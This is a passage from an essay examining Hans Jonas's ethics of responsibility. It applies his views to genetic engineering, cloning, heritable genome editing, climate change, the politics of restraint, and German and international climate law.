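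Jonas thought that in the cases he cared about, the benefits were dispensable. This is plausible for a faster airliner but much less so for a vaccine or a new source of energy. His axiom implies that even these benefits can't justify staking humanity. Many people who don't otherwise follow Jonas would accept that if the danger to humanity were substantial and refraining were safe. But they would agree mostly because of those conditions, and a government that invokes the rule without checking whether they hold may sacrifice a great deal for nothing.

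Tiarsmith describes an optimist who goes further and says that the warnings have a poor record. Since Malthus, forecasters have predicted that humanity would run out of resources, and each time some technical advance has put off the disaster. Tiarsmith replies that it would be reckless to consume at an unsustainable rate, trusting that another invention will arrive in time. The reply is fair, but the record is still a reason to ask whether forecasts of scarcity allow for invention. Regulators have also raised false alarms, which bears on how much precaution the law should require.

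### Warnings that succeed

A warning can also look false because people listened to it. Jonas wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, that people prophesy doom to avert it. He thought it "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made this problem central to his *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". If a prophet of doom persuades people to prevent the disaster, the prophecy turns out to be false, so the prophet looks foolish and people are less likely to heed the next warning. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, but the city repents, God spares it, and Jonah is furious.

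Something similar happened at the end of 1999. Programmers had warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, very little went wrong, and some people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome is little evidence for or against the warning, because we should expect the same whether it was sound or baseless. We need other evidence, such as whether the programmers found faults that would have caused failures, or what happened to people who ignored the warning. Jonas's defense of the alarmists is therefore weaker for predictions of famine or scarcity that failed even though nobody cut back than for warnings that people heeded. False prophets can also use this defense, since they can always claim that their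 warnings saved us.

Dupuy thought the greater obstacle was that people don't believe what they know. They can recite the evidence for a coming disaster and go on living as if it were impossible. He proposed that we regard the catastrophe as our fate, so that we take it seriously enough to prevent it. But if we expect to prevent it, we no longer believe it will happen. Dupuy tried to solve this problem by leaving a small chance that an accident would cause the disaster anyway, as with nuclear deterrence, where people stay careful because the danger never quite goes away.

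Jonas's rule lets people act on a bad forecast without believing it will come true. A town that builds a sea wall need not expect a flood, and thirty years of calm seas wouldn't show that the engineers were wrong to build it. But they must be able to show that there was a real chance of a flood and that the wall was worth what the town gave up to build it.

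## Genetic engineering, cloning and longer lives

Jonas chose most of his test cases from medicine. In the 1972 lecture he discussed longer lives, the control of behavior and the genetic design of future people, and in a 1974 essay he added cloning. Since all four could leave the species in excellent physical health, they fall under the part of his rule that forbids gambling with humanity's essence, and they show whether "genuine human life" is definite enough to forbid anything. Jonas used them as imagined cases that might reveal a principle, so the technologies did not have to exist yet.

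### Longer lives and fewer births

Some biologists at the time hoped to extend life, perhaps indefinitely, by counteracting the chemistry of aging. Jonas asked who should receive such a treatment and thought the only just answer was "everybody". But if people die less often, they must also have fewer children, or the population will grow without end.

Simple arithmetic, which is not in the lecture, shows how sharply longer lives would reduce births and the share of young people. In a population of constant size where everyone lives to the same age, the number of births a year is the population divided by the lifespan. Eight billion people who live to 80 have 100 million babies a year, and a quarter of the population is under 20. If they live to 160, they have 50 million babies a year, and an eighth of the population is under 20. If they live to 800, only one person in forty is under 20.

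Jonas thought that a society with longer lives and fewer births would lose the new perspective of children seeing the world for the first time, which experience can't replace. He hoped that these fresh starts protect humanity from boredom and routine. He also suspected that each of us needs a fixed limit to life as a reason to make our days count. He admitted a "noticeable bias" but said he was not passing judgment, only showing that earlier ethics, which took the human lifespan as given, had no principle for deciding whether to extend it. Lopes (2018), in *A crítica de Hans Jonas ao enhancement humano*, attributes a firmer view to him, that longer lives are objectionable because new births are essential to the human condition.

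The firmer view is hard to defend except at the extreme. In Japan only about one person in nine is under 15, and nobody thinks the Japanese live less than genuinely human lives. Refusing the treatment would also take years of life from people who want them. The children who would have replaced them lose nothing by never existing, since Jonas himself held that nobody has a right to be born. The loss would have to fall on humanity as a whole, and it would be gradual. Jonas has a much stronger case against a world without death, and therefore without children, but he didn't expect that world ever to arrive.

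### From treating patients to managing people

Jonas thought behavior control was much closer to practical use. He had no objection to relieving mental patients of distressing symptoms, which is what doctors have always tried to do. But the same drug or electrode can also relieve society of inconvenient people, and he thought it would be easy to move from one use to the other. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, and whether we should pacify aggressive people with electrical brain stimulation. He thought businesses might take an interest in behavior control too.

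For Jonas, using a drug to change how someone feels or behaves may still be objectionable even if the person consents and the drug has no side effects. Suppose (the example is not his) that a worker resents his job because the machines are dangerous. His employer could fix the machines or offer him a harmless pill that makes him content. Even if he takes the pill gladly, his employer hasn't addressed his complaint. Jonas wrote that each time we bypass the human way of dealing with human problems, we take a further step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

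"The human way" is too loose a standard, though. People drink coffee to concentrate and wine to calm their nerves, and an antidepressant may help within weeks after years of conversation have failed. Jonas hinted at a better test when he contrasted care that enables people with care that preempts them. With medication, a child who can't sit still long enough to read may begin to follow a story and argue about it, so the drug has made her more capable of responding to reasons, whereas the worker's pill makes him less capable. Some cases in between will be hard, but a doctor could use this test.

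### Who designs the future human being

Jonas called genetic control "this most ambitious dream of homo faber" (man the maker). He asked who would design future people, by what standards and with what knowledge. Lopes collects Jonas's answers from later essays.

Designers might want people who are more useful, for instance better suited to space travel. Jonas thought usefulness would be their only possible standard for a radically new kind of creature, because we have no idea what would make it happy. But makers who value a creature for its usefulness have a reason to discard it when it disappoints them. Nobody would know what rights the new creatures had, or whether to call them human.

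Other designers might want to make people better, but Jonas trusted nobody to judge what counts as better. We agree that diabetes, epilepsy and hemophilia are bad, but not whether a cool head is better than a warm heart, or how many people should have each. Standardizing people would also remove genetic variety that looks useless now but later generations may need.

These arguments succeed against drastic redesign but are weaker against small changes, because a child with a slightly better memory would still be human, and we know fairly well what makes human children happy. Parents have often wanted children for a purpose, such as help on the farm, and still loved them.

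But even a small change has to be tried on somebody first, and Jonas asked whether we have a right to experiment on future human beings. An engineer can test a bridge and pull it down, but the only full test of a genetic design is a person who has to live with the result. Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing* quotes Jonas's view that medical experiments threaten to make a person "a passive thing merely to be acted on". An adult volunteer can avoid this by making the aim of the research her own, but an embryo can't. Yet the first use of in vitro fertilization was an experiment on a future person too, and few people now think that doctors wronged Louise Brown, who was born from it in 1978. A first attempt needs a very good reason and strong evidence of safety, but Jonas's objection doesn't rule out every one.

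### Cloning and the right to ignorance

A clone has the genes of somebody who already exists, so cloning needs no theory of the ideal human being. Jonas opposed it for a different reason, that it violates what he called the right to ignorance.

1. People become themselves by finding out who they are as they live, and they can do this only if they don't have the answer in advance.
2. Someone who orders a clone chooses the donor because of how the donor's life turned out.
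3. The clone and those around him will therefore know, or think they know, what he is going to be like.
4. This supposed knowledge will shape what everyone expects of him and what he expects of himself, whether or not it is true.
5. Cloning therefore robs him of the freedom to find out who he is.

Identical twins also share their genes, but they grow up together, so neither has a finished life to measure himself against. The Personalist Project's *Cloning and the right to ignorance* adds an example from the American bioethicist Leon Kass. If a couple cloned the pianist Arthur Rubinstein, they would surely put the boy at a piano early. Hiding from him that he was a clone would be degrading, and he would probably find out eventually.

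Jonas thought that the belief that genes determine a life was enough to do the damage, though he did not claim that the belief was true. A biologist therefore can't refute him by pointing out that Rubinstein's clone might prefer football. But the belief is false, and his argument becomes weaker as people learn this. The son of a famous pianist also grows up under great expectations, yet nobody forbids pianists to have sons. The argument also covers only the cloning of someone whose life people already know about, and a child copied from an early embryo would have no such predecessor.

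Philosophers have nevertheless taken the argument seriously. Havstad (2008) compares it with Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future, and notes that defenders of cloning don't deny that cloning could violate a right to self-determination. *Should cloning be banned for the sake of the child?* finds that arguments from uniqueness and personal identity are harder to sustain than people suppose, but treats this argument as potentially viable.

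Jonas called the cloning of a human being an "inexpiable crime that must not be committed even once". The non-identity problem makes this hard to defend, because the clone could not have existed in any other way. Jonas's duty to the idea of Man avoids this problem, but a single unhappy clone would hardly endanger that idea, so the argument has to rest on respect for the individual. The Italian philosopher Paolo Becchi, to whom Lopes is replying, similarly finds that Jonas argues from human dignity throughout his bioethics, without relying on his metaphysics.

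### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar moratorium

By the time Jonas wrote about cloning, biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some biologists worried about what they might make. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* gives the example of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, carrying genes that would let it transmit cancer.

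In July 1974 a committee appointed by the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to suspend a large category of experiments. The Center for Genetics and Society describes this as an unprecedented and successful pause in basic research. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work, which required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health adopted such rules, with four levels of containment, and made them compulsory for the research it funded. It revised them in 1978 and dropped most of the restrictions over the next few years.

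Jonas published "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" in 1976, during this dispute. *A ciência pode tudo?* (Oliveira and Souza, 2021) explains his position using the version in his 1985 book. Jonas held that people should be free to seek and share the truth without limit, because one person's knowledge takes nothing from anyone else. But he thought this freedom belonged to science as contemplation. Modern scientists learn by intervening in the world, using expensive instruments and money from sponsors who expect useful results, so he held that they are responsible for what they do, like anyone else who acts.

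Jonas found recombinant DNA research disturbing because researchers couldn't discover what a new organism would do by simulating it. They had to make it first, and it would then be alive, able to reproduce and perhaps able to leave the laboratory. He saw the scientists' own moratorium as an admission that research of this kind could not be unconditionally free. He also thought commercial interests soon proved less scrupulous than the scientists. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium.

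The argument shows that society may limit experiments, but not how strict the limits should be. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that after five years of research and billions of altered bacteria, nobody had been harmed. Those early years prove little about the danger, because people had heeded the warning. The record after the rules were relaxed is much better evidence. Laboratories worldwide kept making such bacteria with far fewer restrictions, companies used them to produce insulin, and the cancer-spreading germ never appeared.

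The fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, but that doesn't make the 1974 moratorium a mistake. Nobody yet had the evidence that later reassured people, and waiting some months for guidelines did little harm. The moratorium was also easy to lift, so it was a much smaller commitment than the permanent prohibitions Jonas favored elsewhere. However, the participants at Asilomar concentrated on laboratory safety and left aside what worried Jonas most, the genetic alteration of human beings.

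### Heritable genome editing

Gene therapies usually alter cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In heritable genome editing, scientists alter an egg, sperm or embryo and start a pregnancy with it, so the change can pass to descendants.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued against most uses of such a technique well before anyone tried it. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he accepted interventions that prevent an extreme evil, because we can presume that the future person would consent. He objected to parents choosing traits they merely like. Someone who learns that other people programmed her genes may no longer see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of those who designed her. Habermas quotes Jonas's warning that today's power over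 later generations means "the future bondage of the living to the dead". But he thought Jonas put the matter too abstractly by speaking of the species, because in liberal societies the decisions would fall to parents buying what they wanted for their own children.

Defenders of choice reply that parents already shape their children with tutors, camps and even growth hormones. Habermas answered that a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, but can't do this with her genes. An unedited teenager can't either, but nobody intended her genes, and Habermas, like Jonas on cloning, thinks that knowing about the intention does the harm. His argument doesn't require a theory of purpose in nature, but it does rely on a prediction about how edited people would feel, which he offers only as a suspicion.

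In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He claimed to have edited their genomes with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). The organizers of the summit where he presented the work condemned it (National Academies, *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework*, 2019).

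Jonas did not live to see the birth of two girls with an altered gene, but his questions apply well to the case. One scientist set the standard for the change with poor knowledge, and the girls could not consent. Yet ordinary medical ethics is enough to condemn the experiment, because their father had HIV and clinics could already wash a father's sperm to avoid infecting his children. Two girls with an altered gene also do not threaten the permanence of genuine human life.

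Most of those who have since called for a moratorium likewise rely on ordinary reasons. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reported that a group of 18 scientists and ethicists wanted governments to forbid clinical use for about five years. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations asked for ten years in *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025). They repeated the call that November in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025) because companies had begun to say that the technology was ready. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for at least ten years on the grounds that there is little medical need, nobody has shown the technique to be safe, and ethical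 and governance questions remain open.

The arguments that embryo editing is unnecessary and unsafe could stop holding. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients treated for a genetic disease can still pass the mutation to their children. Most such couples could test their embryos and implant a healthy one, but a few have no healthy embryos. The technique is also improving. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University has tried base editing, a newer method that is often better than earlier CRISPR techniques, on human embryos. This work prompted Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, to ask for a temporary moratorium. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, describes a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing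 genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

Heritable genome editing is currently banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world, according to Flinn's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* counts 29 countries that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty that prohibits it. South Africa is still deciding. Its national research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a public consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two American scholars, Lainie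 Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called that same month for standards backed by credible international oversight.

Jonas's point about irreversibility may also need revision. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods for reversing germline edits undermine the case for a ban. If descendants could undo a change, the dead would have much less power over them. But reversal would come too late for a person who has already grown up with a harmful edit.

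### Whether "genuine human life" forbids anything

Becchi objects that Jonas never says what genuine human life is. Lopes replies that Becchi has confused a *genuine* life with a *good* one. Jonas was describing what human beings can do, and he looked for it in three things only they make: tools, images and graves. To draw a bison, people must separate its appearance from the animal, keep that appearance in mind and change it at will. Toolmakers use the same free imagination for practical ends. People who bury their dead can also picture themselves, as beings who will die. On this account, humans live by an image of themselves that they can revise, so preserving "genuine human life" means keeping that revision possible, without prescribing one fixed nature.

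This also helps answer the biological objection that species evolve and so have no unchanging essence to protect. Jonas can let the genome change as long as the capacity remains. But a transhumanist, who wants to use technology to improve human nature, could then say that refusing to alter ourselves is what closes the future. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois similarly feared that Jonas's sweeping prohibitions would stifle the freedom they were meant to protect. Lopes thinks it is enough to answer that unlimited freedom destroys itself. This answer shows that we need some limits but leaves open whether Jonas chose the right ones.

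More usefully, Lopes says that only a *definitive* loss of freedom counts, since Jonas would accept a temporary one to save humanity. With this addition, the standard forbids engineering a population to be obedient, because such people would never ask for their freedom back. It permits curing hemophilia, and it allows people to live to 150 if children are still being born. It does not support Jonas's absolute ban on cloning, because a clone might grow up to choose a different life from the one expected of them.

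Jonas's standard gives no guidance on most of what parents may soon want for their children, such as a better memory or a lower risk of heart disease. A couple who carry a serious mutation will need to know whether editing is safe and whether they have another way to have a healthy child, but doctors would ask those questions without Jonas's work.

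## Ecological limits, climate change and the politics of restraint

Global warming is an unintended by-product of heating homes, growing food and driving to work, and hardly any of these acts does noticeable harm on its own. That makes it harder to ban than the editing of embryos, which somebody has to decide to do. Jonas thought a slow catastrophe of this kind would be harder to prevent than a nuclear war, and he doubted that democracies would manage to do so.

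### Slow and sudden catastrophe

In *Laudatio*, his speech honoring Jonas at the award of the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, Spaemann (1987) mentioned Jonas's suspicion that nuclear war might not be the hardest threat to overcome. Jonas had argued that leaders are afraid of dying in such a war, whereas nobody alive will suffer the worst of a slow catastrophe. In his own speech that day, Jonas added that a government can avoid starting a war by doing nothing, but people can't stop using nature, because they have to eat and keep warm. They can only decide how to use it and how much.

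Jonas began with the dying Faust in Goethe's play, who imagines a free people living on land won from the sea and rushing to close every gap in the dike. Jonas said the dangerous flood now comes from inside the dike, and that we have to protect the ocean from ourselves more than we need protection from it. The damage is unintended and grows with the success of the technology that causes it.

The success of technology also makes its growth hard to stop. Theis lists the forces that Jonas saw behind this growth, including competition, a rising population, the hope of an ever better life, and governments' wish to dominate and control. Wolsing, in *Responsibility to Nature*, adds that industry now creates the needs it satisfies. For example, nobody needed an iPad before it existed. A company that held back on its own would mostly lose customers to its rivals.

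Climate change fits this description, and Jonas discussed it in his 1979 book, years before most politicians had heard of it. He wrote that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could act like the glass of a greenhouse, and he feared that people might enjoy a few industrial centuries and leave the earth altered for thousands of years. Warming depends roughly on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a year of lower emissions slows the warming but doesn't undo it.

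Jonas was probably too calm about nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. Fear of death gives leaders a reason not to start a war on purpose, but it does much less to prevent an accidental one. A frightened officer might have been quicker to believe the warning.

The imperative of responsibility applies most clearly to the worst cases of climate change, such as a collapse so severe that survivors could think of nothing but finding food. Climate scientists expect great suffering from unchecked warming, but few expect it to end human life. People in a hotter and poorer world could still take responsibility for one another, so warming of this kind may not violate the imperative. The main reason to prevent this more likely damage is the ordinary rule against harming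 other people. Jonas would have accepted this, since he never claimed that the older morality had lapsed. One can therefore want drastic cuts in emissions without accepting his philosophy.

### Who has to give something up

Jonas thought that preventing a slow catastrophe would require people in rich countries to consume less, and so to change the economy that depends on their consumption. He admitted in the 1987 speech that he did not know how to do this without causing mass unemployment, which would frighten voters more than the distant harm. He left the problem to economists. He expected the solution to restrict market freedom somewhat, but he thought that political freedom could be preserved.

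Jonas placed the burden of restraint on the industrial countries, because they had built the technology and consumed most of what it produced. He said it would be "obscene" to preach conservation to hungry people whose need forces them to destroy the land they live on. Development aid had to free them from that need first, though he wanted them to limit births in return. This partly answers the worry that his ethics sacrifices today's poor for the sake of future generations. It leaves open what should happen as poorer countries industrialize and their emissions grow, which has since become one of the main disputes in climate negotiations.

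Jonas's assumption that restraint must mean less enjoyment now looks doubtful, at least for climate change. Germany has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by well over a third since 1990 while its economy has grown. Some of the reduction came from the closure of East German factories, and some German consumption now causes emissions in other countries. But a household gets the same light from wind power as from coal power. Jonas said that the corrections would need ever more technical ingenuity, and that nobody could simply opt out of technology.

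Jonas also put some hope in shocks. He thought Chernobyl and the dying forests had already done more to change people's minds than all the preaching about the distant future, and that further small disasters might frighten people into preventing the large one. The German response to the forest damage partly supports his view. In the early 1980s German scientists warned that acid rain was killing the forests, and in 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove sulfur from their smoke. Most of the forests survived, though researchers still disagree about how much danger they had been in.

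But people could see the brown needles, and cleaner chimneys soon led to cleaner air. The climate responds much more slowly. By the time floods and heat waves are bad enough to persuade everybody, people will already have emitted enough carbon dioxide to cause worse ones. So shocks help least with the slowest catastrophes, the kind that worried Jonas most.

### No vote and no lobby

Jonas had raised the political problem in 1972, saying that "the non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." Elected governments answer to people who can vote, protest, donate money or go to court. Future people can do none of these things, and by the time they can complain, the people responsible will be dead.

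In 1987 Jonas added that majorities will not support selfless foresight of their own accord, since it requires them to give up comforts they are used to. Spaemann went further in his own speech, saying that the conditions for human survival do not depend on a vote, and that if we carelessly agree on something false, it remains false and other people suffer the consequences. He was arguing against philosophers who base morality on agreement among reasonable people.

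Spaemann is right that voting doesn't change the facts, but somebody still has to decide which facts matter and what to do about them, and he conceded that nobody has privileged access to the truth. The unborn have no more influence on a king, a general or a central committee than on an elected government, so their absence is not a special defect of democracy. A dictator who fears a coup next month may think less about the next century than a minister who faces an election in three years. Voters at least include parents, some of whom care what happens to their grandchildren.

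### Bloch and the politics of hope

Jonas titled his book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (the principle of responsibility) in reply to *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (the principle of hope) by the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1885–1977). Bloch had received the same Peace Prize twenty years before Jonas, and Maihofer (1967) praised his philosophy of hope in *Laudatio* as a contribution to peace. Bloch thought that people's daydreams, fairy tales and religions anticipated a better world that socialism could bring about. In that world, he believed, technology would free everybody from toil and people would spend their lives in active leisure.

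Jonas objected first that the planet could not support several billion people living in abundance. They would need more food, raw materials and energy than they could obtain without ruining the earth, and even a perfect source of energy would give off waste heat. This objection applied to capitalism as much as to Marxism. Dinneen quotes Jonas's remark that ecology had put a damper on faith in progress, "socialist no less than capitalist". In 1972 Jonas had said that modern technology has a "utopian" drift whether or not anyone plans a utopia, because its effects add up to a new world.

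Jonas also thought the life Bloch promised would be disappointing. A hobby is enjoyable partly because it is a break from work that other people need. Jonas believed that if everyone had only hobbies and nothing depended on them, the hobbies would lose their spontaneity and come to seem unreal. This is less convincing than his point about resources. Many retired people take gardening or choir singing very seriously, and it doesn't seem to trouble them that nobody depends on what they do.

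Coronel Tarancón (2023) argues in *La sabiduría del temor* that hope extends our present picture of ourselves into the future, whereas fear can change that picture. He also cites Hornsey and Fielding (2016), who found no evidence that messages about progress in cutting emissions were effective. This is a reason to doubt one kind of optimistic message, but Bloch hoped for a different society, which goes well beyond good news about emissions.

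By 1987 Jonas had softened the opposition between the principle of responsibility and the principle of hope. At the end of his speech that year, he said the two come together, provided we hope only for the world to stay habitable and for our species to live on in dignity. He called despair of human reason irresponsible.

### The tyranny and the noble lie

Although Jonas rejected the Marxist utopia, he wondered whether Marxist governments might be better at restraint. Loehr (2024), in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann*, explains that socialism at first seemed to Jonas the more suitable system because it was closer to renunciation. In a defense of the market, the German philosopher Hermann Lübbe recalls another of Jonas's reasons, socialism's claim to unite individual and collective interests. Jonas also noted that an autocracy can impose unpopular measures without winning consent.

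In the most disputed pages of his 1979 book, Jonas explicitly assumed that "we live in an apocalyptic situation", in which disaster will follow if things go on as they are. He doubted that privileged people would give up their way of life voluntarily and thought it might take a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" to make them. Later in the book he said the solution lay in cutting back, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

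Jonas then asked how any government could make people enthusiastic about austerity. In Plato's *Republic* the rulers tell the citizens a myth about their origins, the "noble lie", so that they will accept their places in the city. Jonas thought that politicians might one day have to play a similar "dangerous game of mass deception". They might keep the false ideal of utopia alive because people would make sacrifices out of hope that they wouldn't make out of fear. He imagined a "new Machiavelli" who would have to teach this art in secret. If people can't bear the truth, he wrote, "the good lie must do service". But he wondered whether this underestimated them. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, and inspire more than a few people. He called this "the better hope in dark times".

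The American historian Richard Wolin complained in *Heidegger's Children* (2001) that scholars had entirely neglected Jonas's political chapters, in which Jonas contemplates a benign tyranny. Wolin saw in them an illiberal streak that Jonas shared with his teacher Heidegger. Kerry Whiteside, a political scientist, argues in *Precautionary Politics* (2006) that authoritarianism follows from Jonas's premises. If only experts understand the limits of nature, and the public won't accept those limits, the experts will have to rule. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an ideal communism.

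Dinneen replies that Jonas did examine actual communist states and the difficulties they would face. Dinneen's main defense is that Jonas is applying the heuristics of fear in these passages, describing a tyranny so that readers will dread it and cut back while they can still do so freely, much as a novelist depicts a totalitarian state in the hope of preventing one.

Jonas said much the same in 1987, complaining that people had taken his remarks about the "specter of tyranny" as a recommendation when he had meant a warning. He explained that an extreme emergency leaves no time for the slow procedures of democracy, so we must not let things get that far. He also wanted experts to persuade the public by patiently explaining the facts, and said he was not, God forbid, thinking of charismatic leaders.

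This is good evidence of what Jonas believed in 1987, so it is unfair to call him an advocate of dictatorship. It is weaker evidence about the book, since he was answering critics eight years later. If he had only wanted to frighten readers with tyranny, he would not have needed to list its advantages. Even if he meant the argument as a warning, he conceded in it that tyranny would be the right answer if the emergency became severe enough, and he never withdrew that concession. Defending limits on freedom, as he still did in his memoirs, is not the same as defending tyranny, since every law limits freedom in some way.

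The concession is a mistake, because there is little reason to think a tyranny would be well informed. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Soviet planners also drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Officials who can punish critics soon stop hearing bad news, and bad news about a slow catastrophe is easy to ignore. Dinneen himself asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny.

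In *Responsibility*, Chernilo reads Jonas as favoring a benevolent technocracy, and finds it paradoxical that he wanted technocrats in politics to save us from technocracy in science. He adds that if the ability to govern ourselves makes human life worth protecting, Jonas should have been less harsh about democratic decisions. The noble lie is open to the same objection. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, calls it self-contradictory because it imposes a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom. People can't take responsibility for a danger that their government hides from them. A state that permanently deceived its citizens would keep them alive but take away the capacity for responsibility that Jonas thought essential to human life.

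Coronel Tarancón describes what he calls the eco-authoritarian dilemma, in which the measures needed to protect nature are politically intolerable. He thinks a realistic scientific picture of the catastrophe could make them tolerable, because people accept a lesser evil once they can see the greater one. This is the most attractive version of Jonas's position because it relies on telling people the truth. But scientists can tell us only how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Whether drivers, farmers or shareholders should bear the cost of emitting less is a political question on which people who agree about the science will still disagree.

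### Jonas in West German politics

Jonas's book came out a year before the founding of the West German Green Party, and writers often credit him with shaping it. Ferguson quotes one scholar who says that the book had a significant impact on the Green movement and another who says that countless speeches referred to it, from village ecology groups to the federal parliament. But Ferguson knows of no study in English that shows in detail what the Greens took from Jonas. They made grassroots democracy one of their founding principles, so his remarks about tyranny can't have influenced them much. According to Chernilo, Jonas half complained that the book owed its success more to the rise of Green politics than to its argument.

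The evidence for Jonas's standing among the larger parties is somewhat better. He recalled in his memoirs that Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor until 1982, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, made their views on the book public. He also learned that members of all parties were invoking him in the Bundestag, and that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each refused to let the other claim him. This is his own recollection, partly second-hand, but anyone can check the public parliamentary records. Engholm, Röhrich and colleagues published a conversation with Jonas in a volume on ethics and politics. Björn Engholm, who helped to introduce it, was a leading Social Democrat.

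Other claims have weaker evidence. According to a publisher's synopsis on the website of the bookseller Blackwell's, the United Nations commission on environment and development derived the idea of "sustainable development" from Jonas's book in 1987. The phrase was already in the World Conservation Strategy of 1980, so the commission did not need to get it from Jonas. The synopsis also describes one of the commission's members, the German politician Volker Hauff, as a follower of Jonas, so some influence is possible. But it cites no document, and a shared concern for future generations is not enough to show that one text comes from another.

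Even where politicians quoted Jonas, it is hard to say what difference his ideas made, since a minister can cite a philosopher to support a policy she had already chosen. Dinneen quotes Jonas's admission that he found it hard to judge how philosophy affects the practice of government.

### Future generations in the constitution and the courts

Jonas told his audience in 1987 that persuasion would not be enough and that constitutional law would have to secure any consensus it achieved. He said he was no expert, but described a method lawyers had suggested to him. The constitution could stop leaving decisions about new technologies with possibly irreversible effects to the market. Each such technology would be forbidden unless parliament expressly allowed it by a special act, passed after a long moratorium and perhaps by more than a simple majority. He recognized that this would work only for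 new technologies and would do nothing about the damage already under way.

In 1994 Germany added Article 20a to its constitution, the Basic Law. It obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, mindful of its "responsibility towards future generations". The wording resembles Jonas's, but an official commission had recommended an environmental clause as early as 1983. The article is also much milder than his proposal, since it bans nothing by itself, leaves the means largely to parliament, and gives individuals no right to sue.

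The Federal Constitutional Court gave the article more force in an order of March 2021. The complainants, who included young Germans and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the Climate Protection Act of 2019. The act required Germany to cut its emissions to 55 percent below the 1990 level by 2030 but included too little about the years after that.

The court reasoned as follows.

1. Article 20a obliges the state to work toward climate neutrality, and parliament had adopted the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
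2. That goal leaves Germany a limited amount of carbon dioxide to emit. The government's environmental advisers had put it at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
3. Under the act, Germany would have less than a billion tonnes left after 2030, which is under a year and a half of emissions at the 2019 rate.
4. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so the state would then have to restrict almost every kind of freedom, and do it abruptly.
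5. A law that permits too much now therefore already affects the freedom that the complainants will have later, and parliament must spread the burden fairly over time.

The judges ordered parliament to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, but they did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional. Within two months the Bundestag raised the 2030 target to 65 percent and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

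Step 4 closely resembles Jonas's explanation of his remarks about tyranny, which was that delay will leave compulsion as the only option. Like Jonas, the court also observed that politicians think in terms of elections and that future generations have no voice in current debates. It treated this as a reason for the constitution to limit what a majority may decide. Parliament then acted on the order quickly, without tyranny or deception.

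The order does not cite Jonas, however, and it rests on different grounds. He held that the duty to the future does not depend on anybody's rights. The judges said that the unborn have no individual rights under the Basic Law, and they ruled for living complainants who could expect to live through the 2030s and beyond. People born in 2200 benefit only indirectly, or through Article 20a, which nobody can invoke on their behalf. The judges also held that climate protection has no absolute priority over other interests, though it gains weight as warming gets worse. Jonas's imperative allows no such balancing when humanity's existence is at stake.

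One country's courts can do little about a global problem. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on the obligations of all states. Law students in the Pacific had begun the campaign for it, and the government of Vanuatu had taken it up. The judges held unanimously that both treaties and customary law require states to do their best to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches its obligations may have to pay compensation. They described the present generation as a trustee that must pass on dignified living conditions to later generations.

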